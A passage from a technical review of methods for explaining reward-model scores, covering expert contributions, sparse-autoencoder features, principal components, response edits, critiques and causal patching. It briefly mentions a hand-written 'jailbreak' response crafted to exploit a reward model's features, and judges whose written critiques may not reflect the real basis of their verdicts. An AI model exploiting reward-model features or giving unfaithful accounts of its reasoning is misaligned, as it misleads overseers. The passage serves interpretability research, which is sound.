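H(shares) / log K,

where H is the entropy and K the number of experts, as before. **Global balance** averages the shares over a batch before calculating the entropy:

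penalty = −H(average shares in the batch) / log K.

Local sparsity encourages a few experts to supply most of the contributions on each pair, while global balance favors different experts on different pairs. In the example, the router gave expert 1 most of the weight, but the verdict depended on several experts. The sparsity value is 0.86 for the shares and 0.61 for the routing weights.

**Expert diversity** uses the sizes of the contributions without converting them to shares:

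penalty = 2 / (K(K − 1)) · Σ corr(|contributionᵢ|, |contributionⱼ|)², summed over all pairs of experts i < j.

The training objective adds the three penalties to the preference loss, with coefficients of 0.5 for sparsity, 1 for balance and 1 for diversity.

In the original version, sparsity and balance acted only on the router. They now also depend on the experts' scores, so training can reduce an expert's share either by lowering its weight or by making it score the two responses more similarly. Because the shares don't depend on the contributions' overall size, a pair with a tiny reward gap can affect the sparsity penalty as much as one with a large gap.

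The new diversity penalty also discourages two experts from always receiving weight on the same prompts, which the original penalty allowed. If they did, the sizes of their contributions would tend to rise and fall together, even if their score differences were unrelated.

But the new version also permits two experts to score every response identically, which the original discouraged. Suppose the router uses one of them for cooking questions and the other for legal questions. Their score differences have a correlation of 1, so the original penalty would be high. But their contributions are large on different pairs, so the new penalty can be close to zero. This might help explain why three experts trained on preference-700K got identical descriptions, although Wang and colleagues did not test this.

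### What the descriptions add

The next table compares two sets of descriptions that Wang and colleagues obtained from Reddit data, one using CoCo and the other using routing weights. Each row pairs descriptions of similar topics, but the two may not refer to the same expert.

| Topic | CoCo | Routing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | "Science-fiction and comic-book lore questions answered with specific in-universe explanations" | "Asks for in-universe lore or continuity analysis of a popular fictional franchise" |
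| Cooking | "Cooking questions answered with references to authoritative sources and links" | "Seeks baking advice or ideas, including recipes, techniques, ingredient pairings, or uses for leftovers" |
| Legal problems | "Legal or HR dispute questions answered with assertive, actionable escalation advice" | "Seeks practical next-step advice for a real-world problem, often legal or medical" |

The routing descriptions identify the questions an expert handles, while CoCo's also identify a kind of answer the expert favours. That difference could matter to a developer. Few people would object to a reward model having an expert for legal problems, but they might object to an expert that favours answers telling people to escalate a dispute.

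Ranking pairs by score difference alone also gives descriptions of answers, such as "Terse, witty one-liners rather than detailed explanations". However, the router may have given the expert almost no weight on many of these pairs, as with expert 4 in the example. Wang and colleagues also found that the top-ranked pairs were often repetitive and led to similar descriptions for different experts. In their tests, CoCo did better than both alternatives on most measures.

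Some CoCo descriptions name preferences that a developer might want to investigate, such as "Lengthy, conversational elaborations rather than concise, direct answers" for one expert trained on preference-700K. Other length preferences may remain hidden, because the language model must choose a single pattern. If a legal expert favours answers that are both assertive and long, the description may mention only the assertiveness. A simple check would be to compare the lengths of the favoured and unfavoured responses in the ten pairs.

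## What other ways are there to explain a reward score?

A model with 20 experts can split a score into at most 20 parts, and one expert may respond to several properties of a text. Some researchers therefore look for smaller parts inside the backbone. Others explain the score without looking inside the model, either by changing the response and scoring it again or by having the reward model write out its reasons.

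### Sparse-autoencoder features

A single number in a language model's activations rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and learns to reconstruct the activations from that list. Researchers hope that each entry in the list, called a feature, stands for one recognisable thing, such as profanity.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM on such features. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using 50 million sequences of general text. They used only the activations at the last token of each sentence, because they wanted features of whole statements rather than of single words. Then they removed the layers above the middle one, froze the part of the SAE that computes the features, and put a linear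 head on top. Finally, they trained the head and the remaining layers on ordinary preference pairs. The score is

r(x, y) = Σᵢ weightᵢ · activationᵢ(x, y),

and subtracting the rejected response's score from the chosen one's gives

gap = Σᵢ weightᵢ · [activationᵢ(x, chosen) − activationᵢ(x, rejected)].

Each feature therefore has a contribution, like an expert, and the contributions add up exactly to the reward gap. But a router sets new weights for every prompt, while SARM's weights stay fixed after training. In an invented example, a feature for jokes has a weight of −0.3, and its activation is 2.0 in one answer and 0.5 in the other. It contributes −0.45 to the gap whether the user asked for tax advice or for something funny.

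In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang and colleagues argue that fixed weights make SAE methods less suitable for preferences that vary with the input. This objection is weaker than it looks for SARM, which reads its features at the end of the prompt and response together, so an activation can depend on both. SARM could have one feature for jokes in casual chat and another for jokes in serious advice, each with its own weight. But its training doesn't guarantee this. As Wang and colleagues point out in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, SAE methods learn their features separately from the reward objective, so the features need not match distinctions that people care about.

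SARM divides a reward score much more finely than a breakdown by expert does. The version built from an 8-billion-parameter model has 65,536 features, at most 192 of which are active for any one response. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe features based on the texts that activated them.

| Description | Weight in the score |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 |
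| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 |

The signs are what a developer would want, but the descriptions need checking. One of the three texts shown for "ethical considerations" is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A feature that is active on this line may partly reward polite closings, which its label doesn't mention.

The researchers also took the feature most strongly associated with safe answers in one dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored the responses in RewardBench 2. Scores for the preferred answers to safety questions rose clearly, while scores for all other responses, including the unsafe answers to the same questions, hardly changed. Part of this follows from the formula, since changing a feature's weight cannot affect the score of a response on which the feature is inactive. The experiment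 adds evidence that the feature is active mainly on safe answers.

The largest SARM model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B. The score fell to 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer of the same size replaced the trained SAE, so the pretrained features improved accuracy. But those features may not have kept their meanings, because the layers below the SAE kept changing during reward training, and nothing in that training required each feature to keep representing one thing.

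### When the features do not add up

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes features from publicly available SAEs and leaves the backbone unchanged. It compares how often each feature is active at the last token of chosen and rejected responses, then keeps the 128 features most strongly associated with chosen responses and the 128 most strongly associated with rejected ones. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The reward model measures how far a response's activations point along each of the 256 directions, and a small network with 512 hidden units turns these measurements into a score.

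That network can combine the directions in nonlinear ways, so the score does not split into 256 contributions. A developer who wanted a breakdown would have to use something like Shapley values and decide what it means for a direction to be absent.

The accuracy results also say little about what the directions mean.

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
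| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| All activations | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions, which have no meaning, came within 1.4 to 2.9 points of the selected ones. Most of the information about preferences is apparently spread so widely through the activations that almost any 256 directions capture it.

Liu and colleagues used SparseRM to filter training data. A policy wrote a good and a bad answer to each question, and the researchers discarded pairs in which SparseRM scored the supposedly good answer lower. After training on the remaining pairs, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model favoured the safer response in 79.9% of test pairs, compared with 78.1% without filtering and 78.7% with a standard reward model as the filter. Filtering with the model that used all the activations also gave 78.7%, although that model was slightly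 more accurate than SparseRM on the original test data. The researchers think the selected directions work better on text the policy writes itself, but the differences are small.

SAEs can also be added to an existing reward model. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, searched a reward model for safety features and used them both to deliberately corrupt preference data and to clean it. Liu (2026), in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, used SAEs to detect unstable preferences and reduce wrong verdicts on harmlessness and hallucination benchmarks, without retraining the reward model.

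### Features of the preference data

SARM finds the features of each response and then compares them. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) reverse this order. They first represent each response as an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning), subtract one embedding from the other, and train an SAE on the differences. Each feature then describes a way in which two answers to the same prompt differ, such as "uses emojis". They learned only 32 features for each dataset, of which about four were active on an average pair.

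GPT-5 described each feature from five pairs. A second language model applied the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers dropped descriptions that failed to predict the feature. They fitted a logistic regression in which the log-odds that annotators prefer a response are a constant plus the sum of each feature times its coefficient. These products are again contributions with fixed weights, but they explain the annotators' choices rather than a reward model's score.

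The regression on these features had an average AUC of 0.672 across seven datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. AUC is a measure of prediction on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The researchers calculated that the regression achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They had removed questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. The figure therefore applies only to matters of taste and judgement.

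Some of the preferences were alarming. On LMArena, refusing a request reduced a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the refused requests were often harmful. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and its other results did not change significantly. The feature had therefore identified the pairs that led the model to prefer unsafe answers.

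Fixed weights can also mislead. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability reduced a response's chance of winning by 34 points. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain the result. The researchers read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to these prompts. A reward model that learned a single negative weight for sustainability from them would also penalise answers to questions about sustainability. A router could in principle send such questions to a different expert, if the training data included enough of them.

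Movva and colleagues also used the features for personalisation. Most annotators preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each annotator's coefficient for this feature from 16 of their conversations improved AUC by about 1.1%. The gain is small, but the developer knows exactly what the adjustment covers and can avoid personalising political features. Changing an expert's routing weight, by contrast, changes the influence of everything that expert rewards.

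The method describes the data, so it cannot explain a particular reward model's score. A reward model trained on the same pairs may give a pattern no weight or too much weight. The researchers also acknowledge that their features only correlate with people's choices. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang and colleagues used the features of both SARM and this method as descriptions of components, and found that they predicted new examples less well than CoCo's descriptions did.

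### Principal components of response differences

An SAE has to be trained. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, get components from a standard statistical calculation. For each of 550,000 preference pairs, they subtract the backbone's representation of the rejected response from that of the chosen one:

z = representation(x, chosen) − representation(x, rejected).

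Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction can serve as a linear head, and a backbone whose representation has 2,048 numbers yields 2,048 heads. To adapt the model to a user or a criterion, the researchers score a few labelled pairs with each head and give more weight to the heads that predict them better. The reward gap is then

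gap = Σᵢ weightᵢ · (directionᵢ · z),

which is once more a sum of contributions, with weights fixed for a given user or criterion.

With five examples per criterion and a 2-billion-parameter backbone, the principal-component method picked the better response in 90.0% of test pairs from RPR, against 71.4% for a single trained head. Weighting 100 random heads in the same way reached 84.8%, so roughly 70% of the gain came from having many different heads and a few examples to choose among them. With a larger backbone, principal components reached 93.1%, the single head 84.4%, and the better of two sets of random heads 87.5%.

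One component picked the funnier response in 96.4% of pairs, compared with 69.0% for the single head. The 96.4% figure is optimistic because it comes from the best of 100 heads, selected on the test pairs themselves. The same head was also among the best at user-friendliness, so it may not be specific to humour. Luo and colleagues did not inspect the heads individually to see what each had captured.

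The components should also be interpreted with caution because, apart from a correction for the average difference, they would be the same if the labels were random. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a pair turns z into −z, and the analysis depends on products of z with itself, in which the sign cancels. The components therefore show how responses differ, but labelled examples are needed to find out which differences people care about and whether they prefer more or less of each. Still, the top component was about as accurate on RewardBench as the single trained head (73.5% and 73.3%), perhaps because the backbone had already been a reward model and its representation varied most with what it rewarded.

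The method does show how similar two criteria are, which experts' contributions to one pair cannot show. The component weights for storytelling and humour had a correlation of about 0.87, so a model tuned for one would largely suit the other. The correlation between the weights for scientific rigour and ordinary chat was −0.46.

### Editing the response

With experts, features and components, someone has to work out which property of the text each part responds to. Editing starts from the property. A researcher changes it in the response, leaves the rest alone, and measures

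effect = r(x, edited response) − r(x, original response).

Editing an answer and comparing its scores before and after requires only the scores, so it works on a reward model of any design. Fein and colleagues made this kind of edit when they put a hedge in front of correct answers. It revealed a preference for direct answers, and they didn't need to know where in the model that preference lay. If all the experts shared the preference equally, it might not appear in any expert's description, but adding the hedge would still lower the score.

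When answers are limited to a single token, a reward model can score every possible answer. Movva and colleagues describe work by Christian and others (2025) that did this with a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, to find the highest-scoring tokens. Movva and colleagues doubt that the results carry over to the prompts people normally write.

Edits also combine well with a mixture-of-experts model. The effect of an edit can be split by expert like any other reward gap, with the original response as the reference. For example, if cutting the padding from an answer to a legal question lowers its score by 0.6, and the legal expert accounts for 0.5 of the drop, the developer learns that padding raises the score of this answer and that the legal expert is responsible for most of the increase. The expert's contribution to the original preference pair would show only the second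 of these facts, and only if the expert's description happened to mention length.

It is hard to change only one property of an answer. Inserting a fixed phrase leaves the rest of the text unchanged, but tests only that phrase. To change a property such as formality, researchers need a person or a language model to rewrite the text, which changes other properties too. Suppose that formality lowers a score by 0.2, but any rewrite by a language model raises it by 0.3 because the model also corrects spelling mistakes. A casual answer that scores 1.0 becomes a formal one that scores 1.1, and the researcher wrongly concludes that formality raises the score.

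One remedy is to rewrite the formal version back into a casual one. In this example, the new casual version has corrected spelling and scores 1.3. Subtracting its score from the formal version's gives 1.1 − 1.3 = −0.2, the true effect. This works when both rewrites have the same side effects. It fails for many changes in length, because shortening an answer may delete facts, which the second rewrite then omits or replaces with invented ones. Fein and colleagues' expanded mathematics solutions raise a similar question, since their scores might partly reflect the style of the language model that wrote them.

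For some properties, it isn't clear what a perfect edit would be. An answer can be made longer by repeating content or by adding information, and these changes may have opposite effects on the score. The researcher has to decide which change the question is about.

The effects of separate edits may not add up to the effect of making them together. If removing an apology lowers a score by 0.3 and removing a compliment also lowers it by 0.3, removing both might lower it by only 0.4, because each raises the score more when the other is present. Edits can therefore show that a property matters without giving its share of the score.

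They are also limited to properties that somebody thinks of testing, and internal features can help people think of more. The forum post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* shows a "jailbreak" response that its author wrote by hand after examining which SAE features affected a reward model's output. Scoring the response with the reward model then tested the idea.

### Written critiques and rubrics

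A generative reward model can write a critique before it gives its verdict. The critique is the easiest explanation to read, and it can identify an error in a particular sentence, which no expert or feature does. But it may not explain the score. The model still has access to the whole response when it produces the verdict, so it could favour an answer for its length while writing about its accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg described this gap between plausible and faithful explanations.

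The critique comes before the verdict, so it can affect the verdict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the policy trained against the specially trained judge lost its lead only when the judge reasoned first, so the reasoning evidently affected training. This doesn't show that the judge's written reasons determined its verdicts.

Editing the text could show whether the reasons in a reward model's written critique drive its score. A researcher could delete the sentence that alleges a factual error, or replace it with praise, and have the model generate its verdict from the edited critique. If the score stays the same, that criticism did not drive it. The researcher could also edit the response being scored. If the critique lists a missing citation as a fault, adding the citation should raise the score, and if length does not appear in the critique, adding padding should leave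 the score roughly unchanged. High benchmark accuracy cannot replace these tests, because a model can produce the right verdict for reasons that are missing from its critique.

People's written reasons have the same weakness, which limits their use as a standard. Some annotators in the Community Alignment dataset explained their choices. Movva and colleagues found that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the four features active on the pair, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. They had expected fewer matches, since explanations are often brief and people struggle to describe their own reasoning accurately.

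Rubrics can link a score more firmly to the reasons for it. If a judge marks each criterion separately and the score is a fixed weighted sum of the marks, the score splits exactly into a contribution from each criterion. With weights of 0.5 for correctness, 0.3 for clarity and 0.2 for brevity, an answer that gains one mark for clarity and loses one for brevity gains 0.1 overall. If the judge instead chooses the overall score itself, that score may not agree with its marks.

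Even an exact split of the score into marks doesn't explain the marks themselves. A judge biased toward long answers may give them higher marks for correctness. ArmoRM had the same problem with helpfulness and verbosity. Editing an answer's length and checking whether its correctness mark changes would reveal this bias.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) also summarises a whole dataset, using written principles derived from people's preferences and evaluated with AI annotators. Like Movva and colleagues' features, these principles explain the labels rather than a reward model's score. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI*, including the one against refusals on LMArena, which the written principles missed.

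### How the methods compare

Only edits can test how a particular span of text affects the score, by removing the span and scoring what remains. A critique can quote a span but may be wrong about its effect. SARM reads its features at the last token, so an active feature may not show which words activated it.

| Method | What it explains | Access to the model's internals | Adds up to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
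| Routing weights | Prompt domain | Yes | No |
| Expert contributions | Prompt domain and response property | Yes | Yes, for the reward gap |
| SARM's features | Response property | Yes | Yes |
| SparseRM's directions | Response property | Yes | No |
| Features of preference data | Response property that predicts people's choices | No | Only to its own prediction of the choice |
| Principal components | Response property, usually unnamed | Yes | Yes, for the reward gap |
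| Edits | A chosen property or text span | No | No |
| Written critiques | Whatever the critique mentions, including text spans | No | No |
| Rubrics with a fixed formula | Named criteria | No | Yes |

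## Does a large contribution mean that a component caused the score?

Researchers calculate a contribution by multiplying weights and scores recorded during an ordinary run of the model, and they call such a quantity observational. A causal claim is about what would have happened under different conditions, so testing it requires an intervention, such as removing a component and running the model again. Developers usually want the causal answer, which tells them whether the verdict would change if a component stopped working.

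The contribution of an expert in the final weighted sum shows whether that expert caused the score, but the contribution of a backbone layer often does not, because later layers transform its output and can partly make up for its loss.

### Experts in the final sum

No expert uses another expert's score as input, and the reward is the sum of their weighted scores. Removing one expert therefore subtracts exactly its contribution from the reward gap, as long as the other weights stay the same.

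In one test in *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang and colleagues took the pairs on which each expert contributed most, removed that expert, and counted how often the model's verdict changed. It changed on about 7.2% of these pairs in the Reddit data and 1.3% in preference-700K. The researchers describe this as interventional evidence of the expert's influence. But as shown earlier, the contributions alone determine which removals change a verdict, so the researchers could have predicted every change without removing anything. The test measures how often one expert outweighed all the others. It can't show whether the contributions are correct, because at this level their correctness follows from the arithmetic.

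### Splitting the reward by layer

The backbone is a transformer, a network whose layers each have two parts. Attention moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the vector at each word separately. Each part adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the reward head reads the total at the last token. The score is therefore

r = w · (starting vector + Σ attention outputs + Σ MLP outputs) + constant,

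where w is the head's list of coefficients. Multiplying w by each output separately gives every part its own contribution. A backbone with 32 layers has 64 parts, and subtracting the rejected response's contributions from the chosen one's splits the reward gap among them.

The split isn't quite exact in practice. The model normalises the total before passing it to the head, dividing it by a measure of its size. The contributions add up to the score only if that divisor stays fixed, and removing a component can change the divisor.

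A more serious problem is that the parts depend on one another. Suppose an early MLP detects a citation and records it in a form that has no direct effect on the score. The last MLP reads this record and adds 2.0 to the score. The split assigns 2.0 to the last MLP and 0 to the early one, yet removing either lowers the score by 2.0. A contribution can also overstate a part's effect. If an attention layer adds 1.0 and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.6, removing the attention layer lowers the score by only 0.4.

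### Attribution and patching in two reward models

Activation patching measures a component's effect directly. The researcher runs the model on the preferred response, replaces one component's output with its output from the dispreferred response, and recomputes the later layers. The resulting change in the score is the component's patching effect. Preference pairs suit this method because they supply the two texts it needs.

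In the preprint for his software library *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared this measure with the layer-by-layer split on two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM. For one pair in each of three categories, he ranked all 64 parts by the size of their contribution and again by the size of their patching effect, then correlated the two rankings.

| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
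|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

If contributions predicted causal importance, the correlations would be close to 1. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest contribution, at 5.60, followed by the MLPs in the two layers before it. Nadaf reports that these three MLPs had patching effects near zero. The first MLP had the largest patching effect, at 30.31, and the second had 11.53. In a larger sample, the last MLP was again among the ten largest contributors on at least 192 of every 200 pairs, in both models and all three categories.

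The comparison with patching rests on much less evidence. It covers six combinations of model and pair, and one author did all of it. The 64 parts of one model on one pair are not 64 independent observations about reward models. Outliers also affect the correlation. On ArmoRM's correctness pair, the ordinary correlation was 0.42, but the rank correlation was only 0.125.

The ArmoRM results also describe a simplified score that the model does not use, because Nadaf ignored ArmoRM's gate and measured everything along the plain average of the 19 objectives' directions. That average gives each objective a coefficient of about 0.053. On the question about synonyms discussed earlier, the model's actual coefficient for verbosity was −0.109, so verbosity lowered the actual score but would have raised the simplified one.

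The patching results for the last MLP are also hard to believe. Only the normalisation and the head come after it, so if its outputs at the two final tokens differ by 5.60 along the head's direction, swapping them should change the score by roughly that amount. Nadaf explains the small effects of late MLPs by redundancy, with parallel paths compensating for the loss, but no attention or MLP layers come after the last MLP to compensate for a change in its output.

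A likelier explanation is how the library handles responses of different lengths. It copies activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter text. If the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its original activation. Patching the last MLP then has no effect, because the head reads only that token and no attention layer remains to carry changes from other positions. Changes in early layers can still reach the last token through the many attention layers above them. If the preferred response is shorter, its last token receives an activation from the middle of the other text. This procedure would favour early layers regardless of what the reward model had learned.

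The size of the largest effect suggests a similar problem. Skywork's scores for the two responses in a helpfulness pair differed by 6.4 on average, so a change of 30.31 is nearly five times the average difference. Replacing the first MLP's output at each position combines one word's vector with the MLP's output for a different word. This probably disrupts how the model processes the text, rather than removing whatever made it score one response higher.

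The study therefore gives good reason not to treat a layer's contribution as its effect, but the negative correlations may be due as much to the patching procedure as to the reward models.

### Stronger evidence from language models

Earlier work on ordinary language models supports the general point better. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as those about which sport a person plays. They measured each layer's direct effect, its contribution to the score of the predicted word with the normalisation held fixed. They also measured each layer's total effect by replacing the layer's output at the last token with its outputs from 15 other prompts and letting the change affect later layers.

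They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer should also damage whatever depends on it. But the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers. When they removed an important attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the predicted word's score, also lowered it less. The two effects were poorly correlated except in the late layers, where little computation remains to compensate. One would expect this exception from the arithmetic, and it is the reverse of the near-zero effects that Nadaf found for late MLPs.

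Normalisation causes some of the compensation. Removing a component can shrink the total, so the model divides by a smaller number and the contributions of the remaining components grow. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this offsets about 30% of the direct effect of an attention head (one of several units within an attention layer), on average across many layers. The same can happen in reward models, because they normalise the total before the reward head computes the score from it.

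Researchers disagree about whether such compensation is a reaction to damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposing parts already counteract each other in the undamaged model, and that removing one side only reveals this. Either way, the effect of removing a part differs from its contribution.

Patching doesn't isolate a single part's role either. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan and Arbour, 2026) shows that a patching effect also includes interactions, meaning how much the part's effect depends on the state of other parts. Suppose two attention heads both detect rudeness and a later layer subtracts 1 point if either does. Patching one head changes nothing, and patching both changes the score by 1. A ranking of single patches would miss both heads. Interactions become negligible when the model behaves almost linearly between the original and the replacement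 activation. The final sum over experts is exactly linear for a given prompt, so it has no interactions.

### Audits of experts inside language models

Three audits from 2026 tested whether the structure of mixture-of-experts language models, or of similar models, tells researchers what the experts do.

**Routing statistics and the effect of removal.** Developers sometimes shrink a language model by deleting experts that seem unimportant according to routing statistics. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested four such statistics in three models: how often the router uses an expert, the expert's average weight when used, the average size of its output, and the variability of its output. At each of 200 token positions, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic and, separately, the one that ranked lowest. They then compared how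 much each removal worsened next-token prediction.

They tested four statistics in five layers of each of three models, for a total of 60 comparisons. None met their standard for a reliable effect, and every effect size was below 0.23 standard deviations. They then ranked the experts by routing weight for the token in question, instead of by an average over many texts. This ranking predicted the effect of removing an expert in the last layer of OLMoE, with an effect size of 0.231, but not in the other two models.

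The contrast is weaker than it sounds. One of the 60 comparisons had an effect size of about 0.22 and passed one of the two significance tests but failed the other. Engmann and colleagues also acknowledge that their intervals are wide, so the true effects may not be zero. Redundancy among experts probably accounts for much of the result, because no statistic can predict which expert matters more when the choice of expert hardly matters. In OLMoE's early and middle layers, removing seven of the eight active experts lowered the probability of the correct token by less than 8% on average, compared with about 35% in the last layer.

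Single experts can still have a clear effect. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tested a model with a different kind of router on the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". Removing the top-weighted expert in one layer lowered the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%.

**The router's choice of experts.** In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether routers choose useful experts. Their main test used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token, on its own correct mathematics solutions. At each token, they compared the router's set of experts in the last layer with 32 other sets of eight, sampled from the experts that the router scored highest. They counted as best the set that gave the highest probability to the solution's next token.

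| | Confident tokens | Fragile tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability under the sampled sets | Above 90% | 50% or less |
| Share of all tokens | 78.7% | 6.9% |
| How often the router's set was best | 51.9% | 0.8% |
| Probability with the router's set | 99.6% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best set | 99.8% | 60.6% |

Picking one of the 33 sets at random would find the best one 3% of the time, so the router did worse than chance on fragile tokens by this measure. But the researchers identified the best set in hindsight, and the best of 32 varied sets will usually beat a single one. The router's choices were closer to mediocre than to bad, since its set ranked in the top ten on 36.7% of fragile tokens, slightly above the 30% expected by chance.

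Retraining provides better evidence. Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, about 0.001% of the model's parameters, to prefer the better sets of experts. The new model solved slightly more competition problems, so the original model already contained some useful experts that its router hadn't chosen. A large routing weight therefore doesn't show that an expert was the best one available.

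**Assigned roles and faithful explanations.** *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) studies models that combine several kinds of input, such as film posters and plot summaries. Of the three, these models are the closest to reward models, because their final output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs. Training gives every expert a role. Some specialise in one type of input, one handles information that the inputs share, and one handles information that emerges only from their combination.

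The researchers used an attribution method to find the features that mattered most for a prediction, then measured how much more the prediction weakened when they masked those features than when they masked random ones. A larger difference means a more faithful explanation. On a dataset of app screens, they compared models with and without roles, and with and without a penalty that makes the experts' internal representations differ.

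| Training | Extra drop from masking the identified features |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.5 |
| Roles only | 13.2 |
| Penalty only | 17.5 |
| Roles and penalty | 29.1 |

Assigning roles did not make the explanations more faithful unless the experts also differed internally. The figure of 29.1 is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 11.4 over three runs, but the same penalty also improved this measure on hospital records and films.

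Kim and colleagues also created data in which they knew which role each example required. On examples that could be solved only by combining inputs, the expert for combinations received 16% of the weight, or 27% with the penalty. Equal weights would have given each of the four experts 25%. So an expert's name can be a poor guide to how the model uses it, even when training was designed to make the name accurate.

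Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) reached a similar conclusion about names based on routing in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*. They chose six groups of experts in a language model with 218 billion parameters, based on the texts the router sent them. They fixed each group's supposed speciality in advance, then removed the group and checked whether the damage stayed within that speciality. Only the Arabic group passed their strictest test. Removing the mathematics group also reduced accuracy on general reasoning questions, although the damage looked confined to mathematics when they instead measured the likelihood of the correct solutions.

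### Why reward heads are different

These results don't carry over directly to the experts of a reward model, because no later layer or router reacts to a reward head. When a researcher removes an expert inside a language model, later layers can compensate, and the expert's output can also affect which experts run later. *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced routing decisions back to earlier components in four models and found that the outputs of expert layers usually contributed more to these decisions than attention did.

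Training differs too. A language model's router runs only a few experts per token, so the training loss doesn't reflect how the others would have done. In the reward models that Wang and colleagues study, every expert scores every response, and the loss includes all of their scores. The router can still give more weight to a less accurate expert, as it did on academic questions, but not because the more accurate one was never run during training.

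The first audit also tested averages over many texts, whereas a contribution uses the weight and scores for the pair in question. The audits give reason for caution about inferring causes from routing weights or names, but they are not evidence against the arithmetic of the final sum.

### What an expert's contribution establishes

If the experts are linear, the same reward gap can be split by expert or by layer. Each expert's contribution is its weight times the dot product of its direction and the difference between the two responses' representations, and that difference is a sum over layers. The following invented example has two experts and divides the backbone into two parts.

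| | Earlier layers | Last MLP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking expert | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Academic expert | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The row totals have a causal meaning. For example, removing the cooking expert lowers the gap from 0.4 to −0.2 and reverses the verdict. The column totals don't have this meaning because the last MLP's input depends on the outputs of the earlier layers, so removing those layers would change both columns by an unknown amount. The table also gives a better way to study ArmoRM than averaging its 19 directions. Weighting the directions by the coefficients for a particular prompt and adding them up gives the direction that the model uses for that prompt.

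A developer can tell from the table that the cooking expert determined the verdict, but not whether it did so because answer A cites a source, even if the expert's description mentions citations. The table also doesn't show which part of the backbone detected the citation, or why the router gave the expert so much weight.

To find which words mattered, the developer has to edit the answer and score it again. If they replace the citation with a neutral phrase of the same number of tokens, the two versions also line up position by position. The developer can then patch one layer at a time between the versions and record how each expert's score changes, without the length mismatch that makes the reward-lens results hard to interpret.

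## Can these explanations be used to find and correct faults in a reward model?

To repair a reward model, a developer has to notice a suspicious pattern, confirm that it is harmful, change the model, and check that a policy trained on the new version behaves better. Researchers have tested some of these steps, mostly on different models and for different purposes.

### Reading the experts for a suspect pattern

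*Beyond Routing Weights* presents CoCo as an auditing tool. Most of CoCo's 20 descriptions for the model trained on preference-700K are of qualities a developer would welcome, such as step-by-step reasoning, but three look less welcome.

| Expert | Description |
|---|---|
| 7 | "Lengthy, conversational elaborations rather than concise, direct answers" |
| 10 | "Generic, textbook-style exposition rather than direct answers to the prompt" |
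| 16 | "Broad, tangential exposition rather than direct answers or instruction following" |

These descriptions suggest the model may reward padding, but they don't prove it. Each summarises only ten pairs, and the favoured answers in those pairs may have been better for another reason. For example, the textbook-style answers might have been correct and the direct ones wrong. The instructions for writing the descriptions also suggest the form "one property rather than another", so the language model could describe a difference in accuracy as a difference in style.

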